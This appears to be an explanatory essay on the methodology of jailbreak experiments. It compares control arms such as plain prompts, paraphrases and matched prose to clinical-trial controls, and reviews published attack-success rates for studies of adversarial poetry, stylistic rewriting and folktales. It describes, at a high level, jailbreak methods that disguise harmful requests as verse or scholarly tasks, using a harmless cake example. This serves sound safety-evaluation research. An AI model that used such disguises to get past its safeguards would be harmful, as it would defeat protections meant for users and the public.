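# Choosing control conditions for jailbreak and prompt-perturbation experiments

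## What does a jailbreak experiment measure, and why does it need a control?

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. Before releasing one, a company usually puts it through safety training, which teaches it to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt written to get past a system's safeguards and draw out an answer it would normally refuse to give. Researchers run jailbreak experiments to see how well the safeguards work and to compare models or attacks.

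A model can be made to refuse questions on any topic, dangerous or not. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse school mathematics because they wanted test questions with answers they could check. They gave LLaMA 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, a standing instruction to refuse these questions, and it refused 99.6% of them. When they instead trained the model further on maths questions paired with refusals, it refused 95.5%.

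A jailbreak experiment starts from a dataset of harmful requests. Each request in its original form is a base prompt. The experimenter transforms it, for example by translating it or turning it into a role-play or a poem, and sends the result to the model. A judge, either a person or another model, then labels the answer as harmful or not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that end in a harmful answer. All the prompts that get the same treatment form one arm of the experiment. For example, the poems form one arm, and the unchanged base prompts form another if the experimenter sends those too.

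Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse every question about baking. The base prompt asks how to make a layer cake, and the model declines. The experimenter then rewrites the request as verse. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of verse prompts on 25 models, includes a cake poem as a safe stand-in for the real attack prompts. In the poem, a baker guards "a secret oven's heat", flour lifts, sugar burns, and the closing lines ask for the method. The experimenter sends the poem in a fresh conversation. If the reply gives a recipe, the judge labels it harmful, because a recipe counts as the harm in this example. If the reply declines, or discusses baking as a metaphor without explaining how to bake, the judge labels it safe. If 100 baking requests rewritten as verse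 produce 43 recipes, the ASR is 43%.

In symbols:

ASR = (1/n) Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is one of n base prompts, τ is the transformation, L is the model with its settings, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The notation comes from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a Microsoft position paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues on when two ASRs can be meaningfully compared. The judge assesses the answer against the base prompt rather than the poem, because the experiment tests whether the answer delivers what the plain request asked for. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that different judges can produce very different ASRs for the same answers, and *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that an ASR can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

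### The counterfactual question

That 43% measures how often one model complied with a hundred poems, as scored by one judge. The person who ran the experiment usually wants to know how the verse affected compliance. That requires knowing how often the model would have complied had the prompt differed only in the feature under study. This question is counterfactual, meaning it concerns an outcome under conditions that did not occur, so a single ASR cannot answer it.

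A jailbreak experiment needs a control partly because models comply with some harmful requests without any attack. Maple and colleagues tested eight openly available models on 264 base prompts, both in plain form and under eleven attacks. The rate of harmful answers was 11.08% for the plain prompts and 18.65% under attack. Without the plain prompts for comparison, a reader would attribute the full 18.65% to the attacks, which is about two and a half times the 7.57 percentage points they added. Three of the models gave harmful answers less often under attack. Maple and colleagues suspect several causes, including that the models couldn't understand the transformed prompts or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks.

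In the poetry results, verse raised deepseek-chat-v3.1's rate of harmful answers by about 68 percentage points, from 8.81% on the plain prompts to 76.71% on the poems. It raised magistral-medium-2506's rate by about 54 points, from 22.92% to 77.19%. Judged only by their ASR on the poems, the two models would look about equally vulnerable to verse.

The comparison rate has to come from the same experiment, because borrowing it from another paper is risky. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found two published ASRs for the same attack on the same model, with the same dataset and evaluation system. The paper that introduced the attack reported 57.0%, and a paper that introduced a rival attack reported 45.4%. That gap of nearly 12 points is larger than the average effect in the MLCommons benchmark.

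The plain base prompt is still not quite the counterfactual prompt. A poem differs from a prose request not only in metre and rhyme but also in length, vocabulary and how openly it names what is being requested. Bisconti and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not isolate figurative language, metre, unusual words or narrative framing.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call every edit to a prompt a compound treatment, because it combines the feature of interest with incidental changes of wording. In *Compared to What?*, they show how badly this can mislead, using an experiment that involves no jailbreaks. When they switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, which looks like bias. But when they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence in each question, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference between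 the two rates was not statistically significant.

Yang and colleagues counted changed answers in either direction, whereas an ASR rises only if more requests move from refusal to compliance than from compliance to refusal. A 14% flip rate under rewording therefore does not imply a 14-point rise in ASR. It does mean that the experimenter has to measure the effect of rewording rather than assume there is none.

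Medical researchers faced this problem long ago, and their vocabulary is useful here. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned by chance to either the treatment under test or something else. The patients who get something else are the control group. Their experience shows what would have happened without the treatment, according to guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA (*E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, 2001). A placebo is a dummy treatment that looks and, if necessary, tastes like the real one but lacks its active ingredient. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines blinding as withholding information about who got which treatment from people whom that knowledge might influence.

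Comparable arms are easier to create in a jailbreak experiment than in a clinical trial, because a model can receive the same base prompt in every arm, each time in a fresh conversation with no memory of the last. A patient can't go through the same illness twice, once treated and once not, so trials assign patients at random to make the groups alike. But the treatment is harder to isolate in a jailbreak experiment. A drug company can make the pill without the drug, whereas an experimenter can't give a model verse without also giving it particular words.

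### Estimand and estimate

Before choosing a control, the experimenter has to specify the quantity the experiment is meant to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. Cro, Kahan and colleagues (2022) distinguish the estimand from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number) in *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*.

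They give the example of a diabetes trial that compared weekly with daily insulin and estimated the difference in blood sugar in two ways. The estimate was −0.18 percentage points for the case where everyone kept to their assigned treatment and took nothing extra, and −0.09 regardless of what the patients actually took. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both are legitimate quantities, but the first is twice the second. None of the 255 trials that Cro and colleagues reviewed, all published in leading medical journals in 2020, stated its estimand in full.

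Chouldechova and colleagues apply the distinction to jailbreaks. They imagine a team whose new jailbreak gets an ASR of 0.65, against 0.40 for an older one. These figures are indisputable as a description of what happened, but the claim that the new jailbreak is *better* goes beyond the particular prompts and answers in the test. It concerns quantities that the two ASRs only estimate.

They then apply the same numbers to a trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on standard care. Suppose the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care. Because some patients die in the third year, the new treatment could come out ahead even if it gave no patient any extra benefit. A larger sample would make this comparison more precise but would not correct it.

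Chouldechova and colleagues draw from this two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are comparable. The survival example fails this condition, as does a published comparison that sampled 392 answers per request for one jailbreak and only one for the other. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its estimand.

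To check either condition one has to write the estimand down. That means fixing a criterion s for what counts as a harmful answer, a distribution 𝒟 from which the requests come, and the conditions of the attack, such as how many tries the attacker gets. With one try per request, the estimand is the probability

α(τ) = Pr[s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1], with P drawn from 𝒟.

This resembles the formula for the ASR, but validity can fail where the two differ. The ASR replaces s, the verdict of an ideal expert, with J, the verdict of whatever judge the experimenter could get, and it uses a dataset to stand in for 𝒟. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts on which models "failed" at rates of 0.31 to 0.52 with no attack. Some of the prompts were innocuous, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A high ASR on such prompts is poor evidence of danger,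 no matter how good the judge is.

The framework doesn't specify which difference between arms an experimenter should estimate. Subtracting the rate for unchanged base prompts from the rate for poems gives the total effect, α(τ) − α(I), where I is the transformation that leaves a prompt as it is. Subtracting the rate for a control rewriting c, which shares everything with the poem except the verse, gives the specific effect, α(τ) − α(c). A company that wants to know whether poems get past its safeguards needs the total effect, while a researcher who believes that verse itself defeats safety training needs the specific effect. Bisconti and colleagues also need the specific effect, because they set out to test whether poetic framing *alone* is responsible, but their large experiment, with 1,200 plain prompts and 1,200 poems made from them, estimates the total effect.

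### The candidate controls

For the cake poem, the possible control arms would look like this:

- Original-prompt control: the plain request for a layer-cake recipe, sent once.
- Resampling control: the same plain request, sent as many times as the experimenter tries the attack.
- Neutral-paraphrase control: the request in other plain words, with no verse.
- Matched control: ornate prose as long as the poem, with the same oven, flour and sugar, but no metre or rhyme.

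A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so an attack with many tries can succeed by luck. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want any new jailbreak that uses several tries to beat resampling. Yang and colleagues prefer a paraphrase as the control, which they liken to a placebo, though they add that the right reference depends on the analysis.

Nikolić and colleagues built something close to a matched control for another purpose. They wanted to trigger a model's ordinary safety training with harmless questions, so they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or other alarming things. Because odd vocabulary might by itself make a problem harder, they also wrote a strange but unthreatening version of each, with unicorns and magic potions in place of the bombs. They used this version as a filter, keeping only problems that the model still solved in unicorn form, rather than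 as a separate experimental arm with its own rate.

A matched arm could completely change how we interpret the poetry result, because the two published averages don't separate the effect of verse from that of ornate language. Averaged over the 25 models, the ASR was 8.08% for the plain prompts and 43.07% for the poems, a total effect of 35 points. If ornate prose without metre or rhyme had reached 10%, the specific effect of verse would be 33 points, nearly the whole rise. If the prose had reached 40%, verse would account for only 3 points, and most of the rise would come from ornate language in general.

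## What has clinical research found about the choice of control group?

Bisconti and colleagues did not test ornate prose, so the 33 and 3 points that verse might contribute to the poetry result were hypothetical. Clinical researchers can measure how much the choice of control matters because they have tested similar treatments against different controls in hundreds of trials.

### The question behind each control

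*The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) sorts the common controls by the question each is used to answer. An expert panel wrote the paper for the US National Institutes of Health, focusing on treatments such as psychotherapy, for which a convincing placebo is hard to make.

To find out whether a treatment works at all, researchers compare it with no treatment or with a waiting list. People in a no-treatment group know that the trial won't treat them, while people on a waiting list get the treatment after the researchers have taken their measurements.

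Researchers compare a treatment with a rival treatment or with usual care to find out whether it improves on what is already available. Usual care is whatever patients normally get in the trial's setting, which could be drugs, counselling or very little.

To find out *why* a treatment works, researchers need a control that closely resembles it. An attention control gives patients as much contact with staff as the treatment does, without the content that is supposed to help. Researchers also use placebos for this purpose, including active placebos, which imitate the drug's side effects.

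Ten weeks of cognitive therapy could help patients more than being on a waiting list, but no more than ten weeks of sympathetic conversation. These results would be compatible, because the therapy would be helping patients through something other than its cognitive techniques.

The labels are less reliable than this scheme suggests. Freedland and colleagues mention two trials with "attention-placebo" groups, but one group was offered a health enhancement programme and the other support and discussion. In *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (2023), Tong, Ho and colleagues reviewed trials of digital therapies for depression. Only two of the 44 trials that used usual care as a control described that care in detail.

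### Waiting lists against usual care

The best-documented case is psychotherapy for depression. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) pooled 333 randomised trials with 41,480 participants and converted every result into Hedges' g, because the trials used different depression scales. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. A g of 0.5 means that the average treated patient scored half a standard deviation better than the average control patient.

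The therapies had an effect size (g) of 0.95 in trials that compared them with a waiting list and 0.63 in trials that compared them with usual care, so they looked about 50% more effective in the waiting-list trials. That difference is large for psychiatry. Cuijpers and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that put the gap between the two controls at 0.29, about the same as the advantage of antidepressants over placebo.

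The type of control group was not randomly assigned across these trials, and the two sets of trials differed in other ways. For example, waiting-list trials more often recruited from the community and more often used guided self-help. But the gap remained after Cuijpers and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had found, and when they kept only the 36% of trials with a low risk of bias.

Patients on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations over the trial, compared with 0.64 for patients in usual care. Patients in therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, 1.52 and 1.44. Most of the gap therefore came from the control arms.

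Plessen, Karyotaki and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*, found a smaller gap. They ran 4,281 meta-analyses on 415 trials, covering the defensible combinations of inclusion rules and statistical methods. The average g was 0.66 with waiting-list controls and 0.52 with usual care. The choice of statistical method mattered more than the choice of control group. One common model gave an average of 0.66, while a method that corrects for exaggerated effects in small studies gave 0.18, though Plessen and colleagues think it may overcorrect. Four of the same researchers worked on both analyses, so this study is not independent confirmation.

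### Does waiting hold patients back?

Usual care often includes real treatment, so patients who get it should improve more than patients who get nothing. A larger effect against a waiting list than against usual care therefore isn't necessarily an error. But a reader would be wrong to take it for the effect against no treatment if waiting left patients worse off than no treatment would have.

In 2014, Furukawa and colleagues compared different controls in trials of cognitive behavioural therapy and found that patients fared worse on waiting lists than in no-treatment groups. They suggested that the waiting list might be a "nocebo", the harmful counterpart of a placebo. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2019), a paper on nocebo effects in psychotherapy, describes the proposed mechanism: patients expect little from the waiting period, and they give up their own ways of coping because they expect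 effective treatment later. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* (2021) offers anecdotal support, mentioning a smoking trial in which some people who had to wait decided to put off quitting.

Tong and colleagues doubt the nocebo explanation because the waiting-list patients in their review got better. Their depressive symptoms fell by 0.23 standard deviations in the first eight weeks and by 0.29 at measurements taken between weeks 9 and 24. But this improvement doesn't rule out a nocebo effect, since the same patients might have improved more without the promise of treatment. Tong and colleagues concede that they would need a pure no-treatment group to rule it out.

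Trials in prisons don't show the pattern that Furukawa and colleagues found. *Outcomes of Psychological Therapies for Prisoners With Mental Health Problems* (Yoon, Slade and Fazel, 2017) pooled 37 trials and found an effect of 0.77 against no treatment and 0.71 against a waiting list. If being on a waiting list had made prisoners do worse than they would have with no treatment, the effect against a waiting list should have been larger, although both estimates are imprecise. Against usual treatment or another therapy, the effect was only 0.21.

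The cleanest way to test the effect of a waiting list is to randomly assign people to one and keep everything else the same. Cunningham and colleagues (2013) came close to this with 185 problem drinkers in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*. Everyone got the same materials, but the researchers told some people they were in the treatment group and others they were on a waiting list. The researchers concluded that waiting-list trials should be interpreted cautiously, and they questioned the ethics of making people wait when they are ready to change.

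There is strong evidence that depression therapies look more effective when compared with waiting lists than with usual care, but much weaker evidence that waiting itself does harm.

### A field where the control seemed not to matter

Aminov, Rogers and colleagues (2018), in *What do randomized controlled trials say about virtual rehabilitation in stroke?*, reviewed 33 trials of virtual-reality exercises for people recovering from a stroke. In 21 trials the control patients got extra conventional rehabilitation to match the time the others spent in virtual reality. In the other 12 they got only their usual therapy. Aminov and colleagues called the first kind of control active and the second passive, and found no significant difference between the effects of virtual reality measured against each (p = 0.83).

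This is useful but limited evidence that weak controls don't inflate every effect. Even the passive control groups received therapy, unlike a waiting-list group. The trials also averaged only about 15 patients per arm, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

A review by Laver and colleagues, which Aminov and colleagues summarise, does suggest a difference. In 22 studies that compared virtual reality with conventional therapy, virtual reality had almost no advantage for arm function (0.07). In ten studies that added virtual reality to usual care, the advantage was 0.49, but the extra therapy time could explain some or all of that benefit.

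### Active placebos

Patients can sometimes tell a plain placebo from the drug. If the drug causes a dry mouth or drowsiness, a patient who feels neither may guess that the pill is a placebo, expect less from it and report less improvement, which makes the drug look more effective than it is. An active placebo contains a substance with similar side effects, so patients in both groups have similar reasons to believe they are taking the drug.

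Side effects could plausibly raise patients' expectations and so improve the results they report, but researchers have had trouble finding this effect. Cochrane's *Do treatment effects in randomised trials differ when using active placebo* (2023) reviews 21 trials that gave some patients an active placebo and others a standard one. Patients on active placebos reported results only 0.08 standard deviations better, and the confidence interval included zero. In the five trials with a low risk of bias, the difference was 0.24 and statistically significant, but those trials weren't typical of clinical practice.

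Laursen, Broager and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomized trials*, gathered far more trials (1,698, with 727 in the main analysis), but had to compare separate trials of similar treatments. The estimated benefit of the drugs, measured in odds, was 2% larger in trials with standard placebos than in trials with active ones, but the data were compatible with anything from a 23% exaggeration to a 24% underestimate. Results also varied a lot between treatments, so active placebos may matter greatly in some cases, but Laursen and colleagues couldn't identify which ones.

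### Taking a treatment apart

A dismantling trial compares a full treatment with the same treatment minus one component. *Comparative Effectiveness of Behavioral Interventions on Quality of Life for Older Adults* (2019) describes such a trial of HABIT, a five-component programme for people with mild cognitive impairment. The researchers withheld one component at random. Patients and their partners, who had advised on the design, favoured it because everyone would still get substantial treatment. The trial measured the effect of withholding a component rather than the benefit of adding it.

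Removing a component from an attack can lower the success rate much less than adding it to the plain request raises it, if another component can substitute for it. Suppose that the cake request succeeds 8% of the time in plain words, 40% with metaphor alone, 40% with verse alone and 43% with both. Removing either feature from the full attack lowers the success rate by 3 points, so an experimenter who tried only removals might conclude that neither feature matters much. To discover that either one adds 32 points to the plain request, the experimenter also has to test each feature on its own.

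Three-arm trials, which randomise patients to no treatment, a placebo or an active treatment, separate three sources of improvement. The change in the no-treatment arm shows how much patients improve by themselves. Any further change in the placebo arm comes from receiving *a* treatment, and any change beyond that in the active arm comes from the active ingredient. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) collected 37 such trials, with a total of 2,900 patients. According to *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* (2019), spontaneous change in three-arm trials accounts for 35% of the apparent treatment effect in depression and 45% in nausea.

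A jailbreak experiment with three arms allows the same subtraction. If I is the unchanged prompt, c the control rewriting and τ the attack, then

α(τ) − α(I) = [α(c) − α(I)] + [α(τ) − α(c)].

The left side is the total effect. The first bracket is the effect of the control rewriting, and the second is the specific effect if c differs from the attack only in the feature under study. An experiment without c can measure only the total effect.

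Regulators often recommend a different set of three arms: the new drug, a placebo and an established drug. *EMA and FDA psychiatric drug trial guidelines* (2021) counts ten guidelines from the European Medicines Agency that do so. The established drug serves as a check on the trial. If neither drug beats the placebo, the trial may have been unable to detect a real effect. A well-tested jailbreak could play this role in a prompt experiment. If both attacks fail, the experimenter should suspect the setup before concluding that the new attack is useless.

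### Rivals chosen by the sponsor

A comparison with an established treatment is fair only if the researchers use that treatment properly. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres and colleagues studied company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. The three claims in the title cannot all be true for the same patients and the same outcome.

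Heres and colleagues looked for ways a sponsor could bias a trial, including the choice of doses, how quickly they were raised, the criteria for admitting patients, the statistics and the wording of the results. Too low a dose can make a rival drug look less effective, and raising its dose too fast can cause needless side effects. Freedland and colleagues note that researchers' allegiance to a particular therapy can also bias results.

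Jailbreak researchers who test their own attack against someone else's are in the same position as a trial sponsor. The published comparison that allowed one jailbreak 392 sampled answers per request and another only one in effect underdosed the second. One attack scored nearly 12 points higher in the paper that introduced it than in a competitor's paper. That fits the same pattern, but we can't tell from one pair of figures whether allegiance caused the difference.

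### Matching the control to the purpose

The panel unanimously agreed that the most important consideration in choosing a control is whether it fits the trial's main purpose. It thought many arguments about controls are really about what the trial is for. Freedland and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to be wary of requesting a different control if it would change the research question. They ask researchers to explain their choice and say which alternatives they rejected.

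The panel also separates two qualities that people tend to confuse. A control is formidable if it is hard to beat because it produces a lot of improvement itself, and stringent if it rules out other explanations for the result. An excellent rival therapy is formidable, but beating it doesn't show which ingredient of the new treatment caused the better result. The panel calls it misguided to equate either quality with a trial's rigour. A formidable control can lead researchers to abandon a promising treatment too early, while a weak one in a late trial can let a useless treatment into practice.

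By this standard, the original prompt is the right control for measuring the total effect of verse, but using it is a flaw if the paper attributes that whole effect to metre and rhyme.

### From patients to prompts

Most clinical controls have a rough counterpart in a prompt experiment:

| Clinical control | What it tests | Nearest prompt arm |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Whether the treatment does anything | Original-prompt control |
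| Waiting list | The same, though waiting may hold patients back | Original-prompt control with unusually blunt base prompts |
| Usual care | Whether it improves on what patients already get | Whatever an ordinary user would try after a refusal |
| Attention control | Whether the content matters, or only the time and contact | Resampling control, with as many tries as the attack |
| Placebo | Whether the active ingredient matters | Neutral-paraphrase control |
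| Active placebo | The same, with side effects imitated | Matched control |
| Treatment minus one component | What that component contributes | The attack minus one feature |
| Rival treatment | Which treatment works better | An established attack with equal tries and tuning |

The waiting-list row is the loosest fit, because a model can't delay complying in anticipation of a better prompt. But a control arm's compliance rate can still be artificially low. If a dataset's requests are worded so bluntly that the model refuses them more often than the same requests in ordinary language, almost any rewriting will appear to work.

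A depressed patient may recover on their own during a trial, but a model with fixed weights doesn't become more compliant with time. The original-prompt control therefore doesn't need to account for spontaneous recovery. It measures how many requests the model would have answered anyway, such as the 8.08% of plain prompts that succeeded in the poetry study. The closest equivalent to an illness changing on its own is a company updating its model during the experiment, which the experimenter can guard against by running all the arms over the same period.

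Active placebos and matched controls also address different sources of bias. Side effects bias a drug trial mainly by letting patients guess which pill they have. A model in a fresh conversation sees only one arm and has no expectations about treatment, but a poem's length and vocabulary can directly affect the model's answer. The weak evidence for active placebos is therefore no reason to leave out a matched control. Human judges may still have expectations about the arms, so blinding them remains relevant.

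The sizes of clinical effects also don't carry over to jailbreak experiments. The effect of depression therapy was a third smaller against usual care than against a waiting list, but that gap depends on how depressed people behave while they wait and on what their doctors do for them. It gives no reason to take a third off a jailbreak's attack success rate.

Jailbreak researchers can measure the effect of the control directly, so they don't need to borrow a correction factor. Cuijpers and colleagues had to compare trials that differed in their patients, therapies and methods, and adjust for those differences as well as they could. Because a model carries nothing over between arms, an experimenter can send it the same 100 base prompts under each control in the table and see how much the estimated effect changes.

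## What can a comparison with the original prompt show?

The simplest control in that table, the unchanged base prompt, gives the total effect. The adversarial poetry study by Bisconti and colleagues is a good test of which claims a total effect can support, because the effect it reports is large and the paper draws strong conclusions from it.

### The poetry experiment

Bisconti and colleagues took their 1,200 plain prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs safety benchmarks. A language model turned each prompt into verse, using the same instructions every time. The researchers collected one answer per prompt from each of the 25 models, which came from nine companies. Three openly available models judged the answers, and people checked a sample of the verdicts.

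The rise from 8.08% to 43.07% averages very different results. DeepSeek's models rose by 62 points and Google's by 57, but OpenAI's rose by only 7 and Anthropic's by 3. Seven of the nine companies had increases of more than 20 points.

ASR fell for one model, Anthropic's claude-haiku-4.5, which gave harmful answers to 2.27% of the plain prompts and 0.60% of the poems. With 1,200 prompts, that is about 27 harmful answers against 7, too big a drop to attribute to chance. Bisconti and colleagues write that the effect holds uniformly, which is true of the company averages but not of every model.

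The comparison with the original prompt doesn't show why Haiku did better. It may have detected the requests, failed to interpret them, or treated verse itself as suspicious. Maple and colleagues suspect similar causes in their own benchmark and point out that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". Sending Haiku poems that really are about cake would help distinguish these explanations.

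Verse could still help an attacker against Haiku despite the fall in ASR. Replacing plain prompts with poems would lower the attacker's success rate, but trying both might raise it, because some of the seven successful poems may have carried requests that failed in plain form. The total effect is the net of requests that moved from refusal to compliance and requests that moved the other way, and we can't tell from two ASRs how many there were of each.

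### Other styles, same control

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) used the same control on a wider range of attacks. It came from the same laboratory as the poetry study and also started from MLCommons requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote each request in five styles, including bureaucratic prose and theological debate. The researchers then placed each rewritten text in a template with instructions to perform a scholarly task on it. They tested 31 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also one of the three judges. They told the judges to label uncertain cases as harmful.

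The original prompts had an ASR of 3.84%. Rewriting them in the five styles gave ASRs from 36.83% to 64.68%, with a combined rate of 55.14%, so the total effect was about 51 points. The rise was again smallest for Anthropic's models, at 14 points, and was largest for Moonshot AI's, at 72.5. On the rewritten prompts, the ASR of individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

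Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that verse seemed to make safer, had an ASR of 25.5% here. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) tested 26 models on requests disguised as folktales, and Haiku had the lowest ASR, though it was still 33%. Results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b varied just as much. Its ASR was 8.94% on the machine-written poems and 55.6% in the humanities benchmark, while the attacks that Maple and colleagues used raised its rate by only 3.3 points. A total effect therefore describes how one model responds to one kind of rewriting, not how well it resists unusual language in general.

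The five styles are also partial controls for one another. The same model rewrote the requests in every style, so the 28-point gap between the strongest and the weakest can't come from rewriting alone. But each style had its own template and scholarly task, so the gap could come from either the style or the task. An arm that put the plainly worded request into each template would have separated the two effects.

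### What the total effect is good for

Turning a request into a poem adds metre, imagery, extra length and odd vocabulary all at once. An attacker has no reason to care which of these worked, and neither does a company deciding whether its safeguards are adequate. The study's figures imply that deepseek-chat-v3.1 would give about 679 more harmful answers if people sent it a thousand of these requests as poems rather than in plain form, and a finer control would not change that number.

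MLCommons includes the total effect in its jailbreak benchmark as the "Resilience Gap". Maple and colleagues grade each model on its rate of harmful answers under attack, and the gap measures how much of that rate the attacks produced.

Averaging the gap over models can hide a large risk to some of them. The mean gap across all eight models was 7.57 points, but the three smaller models averaged about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Attackers can choose which model to attack, so the 21-point figure is more relevant than the overall mean to anyone running a small model.

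A researcher needs no comparison to show that a model can produce a harmful answer, because a single example proves it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of ASRs. Besides the machine-written verse, Bisconti and colleagues tested 20 poems written by hand, and the judges labelled gemini-2.5-pro's answers to all 20 as harmful. Even if only one of those labels was right, Google would have had something to fix.

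Someone has to check that the label is right before a flagged answer counts as proof. When Maple and colleagues compared their automated judge with human verdicts, it had wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers. It can't have erred that often in the benchmark itself, where it flagged only 11.08% of all answers to the plain prompts, so the answers used for the check were probably harder to judge.

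A harmful answer proves that a model can fail, but Haiku's 0.60% on the poems did not establish that it could resist disguised requests, as the folktale results showed. A harmful answer to a poem also doesn't prove that the poem was necessary, since the plain request might have worked too. To claim that verse got past a safeguard, and not just that the safeguard failed, researchers need the original-prompt control.

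### Is the verse responsible?

Bisconti and colleagues claim more than a total effect. They conclude that surface form alone is enough to defeat safety training, and that poetic form matters more than the request's topic. Their main evidence is that ASR rose in all twelve hazard categories they tested, with increases ranging from 25 points for sexual content to 45 points for privacy.

This consistency rules out the explanation that the poems merely exploited a gap in the safeguards for one topic, because the rise would then have been concentrated in that topic. But it can't show whether the verse itself caused the rise, because the poems in every category also differed from the base prompts in length, vocabulary and imagery. If unfamiliar words weaken refusals, for example, ASR would also have risen in all twelve categories.

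The experiment still supports a strong causal claim. Each base prompt appears in both arms, with the same models and judges, so something about the rewriting almost certainly caused most of the rise. But that could include anything the rewriting model did. One model wrote all 1,200 poems under one set of instructions, so its tendencies are part of the treatment. It may have tended to open with a scene, for example, or to replace blunt nouns with gentler ones. A larger sample from the same model would contain the same tendencies. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that human authors or other ways of generating verse might give different results. The 35-point rise should therefore be attributed to this particular way of making poems rather than to poetic form in general.

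The 20 hand-written poems had an even higher ASR, 62% across the 25 models, but they don't solve this problem. The paper's results tables give no rate for prose versions of those 20 requests, so the 62% can't be used to estimate any effect of rewriting them as poems.

Using the 8.08% from the larger experiment wouldn't help, because the requests were different. The hand-written poems focused on cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and AI systems escaping control, and their success rate depended heavily on the subject, with 84% for a request about code injection and 24% for one about psychological abuse. A different mix of subjects would have produced a different average. For the same reason, the 19-point gap between the hand-written and machine-written poems is poor evidence that people write more dangerous verse than models do. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* has a similar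 problem when it compares its own 71.3% with the 62% and calls the result an "escalation", because both figures are attack rates with no baseline subtracted.

Within weeks of the poetry study, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) pointed out that the study never tried experimental prose, which breaks the usual conventions of syntax and exposition, and argued that such prose might work even better than verse. This is a conjecture, but nothing in the poetry results contradicts it. If it is right, the weakness lies in how models handle unfamiliar language, and poetry is one example. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) removed and added poetic devices and found that no single device was necessary or sufficient, which fits this reading.

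### Ratios and differences

The summary of the poetry study reports ASRs "up to 18 times higher" than the prose baselines. That figure comes from a single model, Alibaba's qwen3-max, which started at 2.93%. Over all 25 models the ratio is about 5. These are some of the study's results, with the ratios worked out from its two rates:

| Model | Plain prompts | Poems | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
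| qwen3-max | 2.93% | 55.44% | 52.51 | 18.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82% | 8.94% | 8.12 | 10.9 |
| deepseek-chat-v3.1 | 8.81% | 76.71% | 67.90 | 8.7 |
| magistral-medium-2506 | 22.92% | 77.19% | 54.27 | 3.4 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 2.27% | 0.60% | −1.68 | 0.3 |
| All 25 models | 8.08% | 43.07% | 34.99 | 5.3 |

Switching from the original prompts to verse adds about 81 harmful answers per thousand requests from gpt-oss-120b and 543 from magistral-medium-2506, yet the ratio of the verse rate to the original rate is about three times as high for gpt-oss-120b. A small increase can produce a very large ratio when the original rate is close to zero, whereas magistral's original rate is high enough that its ratio couldn't exceed 4.4 even if every poem succeeded.

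Ratios are also unstable when the baseline includes only a few harmful answers. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, attacks raised the rate of harmful answers about violent crime from 1.56% to 16.67%, a ratio of nearly 11. Eight models each answered 24 plain prompts in that category, so 1.56% is three answers out of 192. With two harmful answers the ratio would have been 16, and with four it would have been 8. The difference of about 15 percentage points would have changed by only about half a point in either case.

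Judges' mistakes distort ratios even when the sample is large. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true success probability α and the ASR that an experimenter can expect to observe:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

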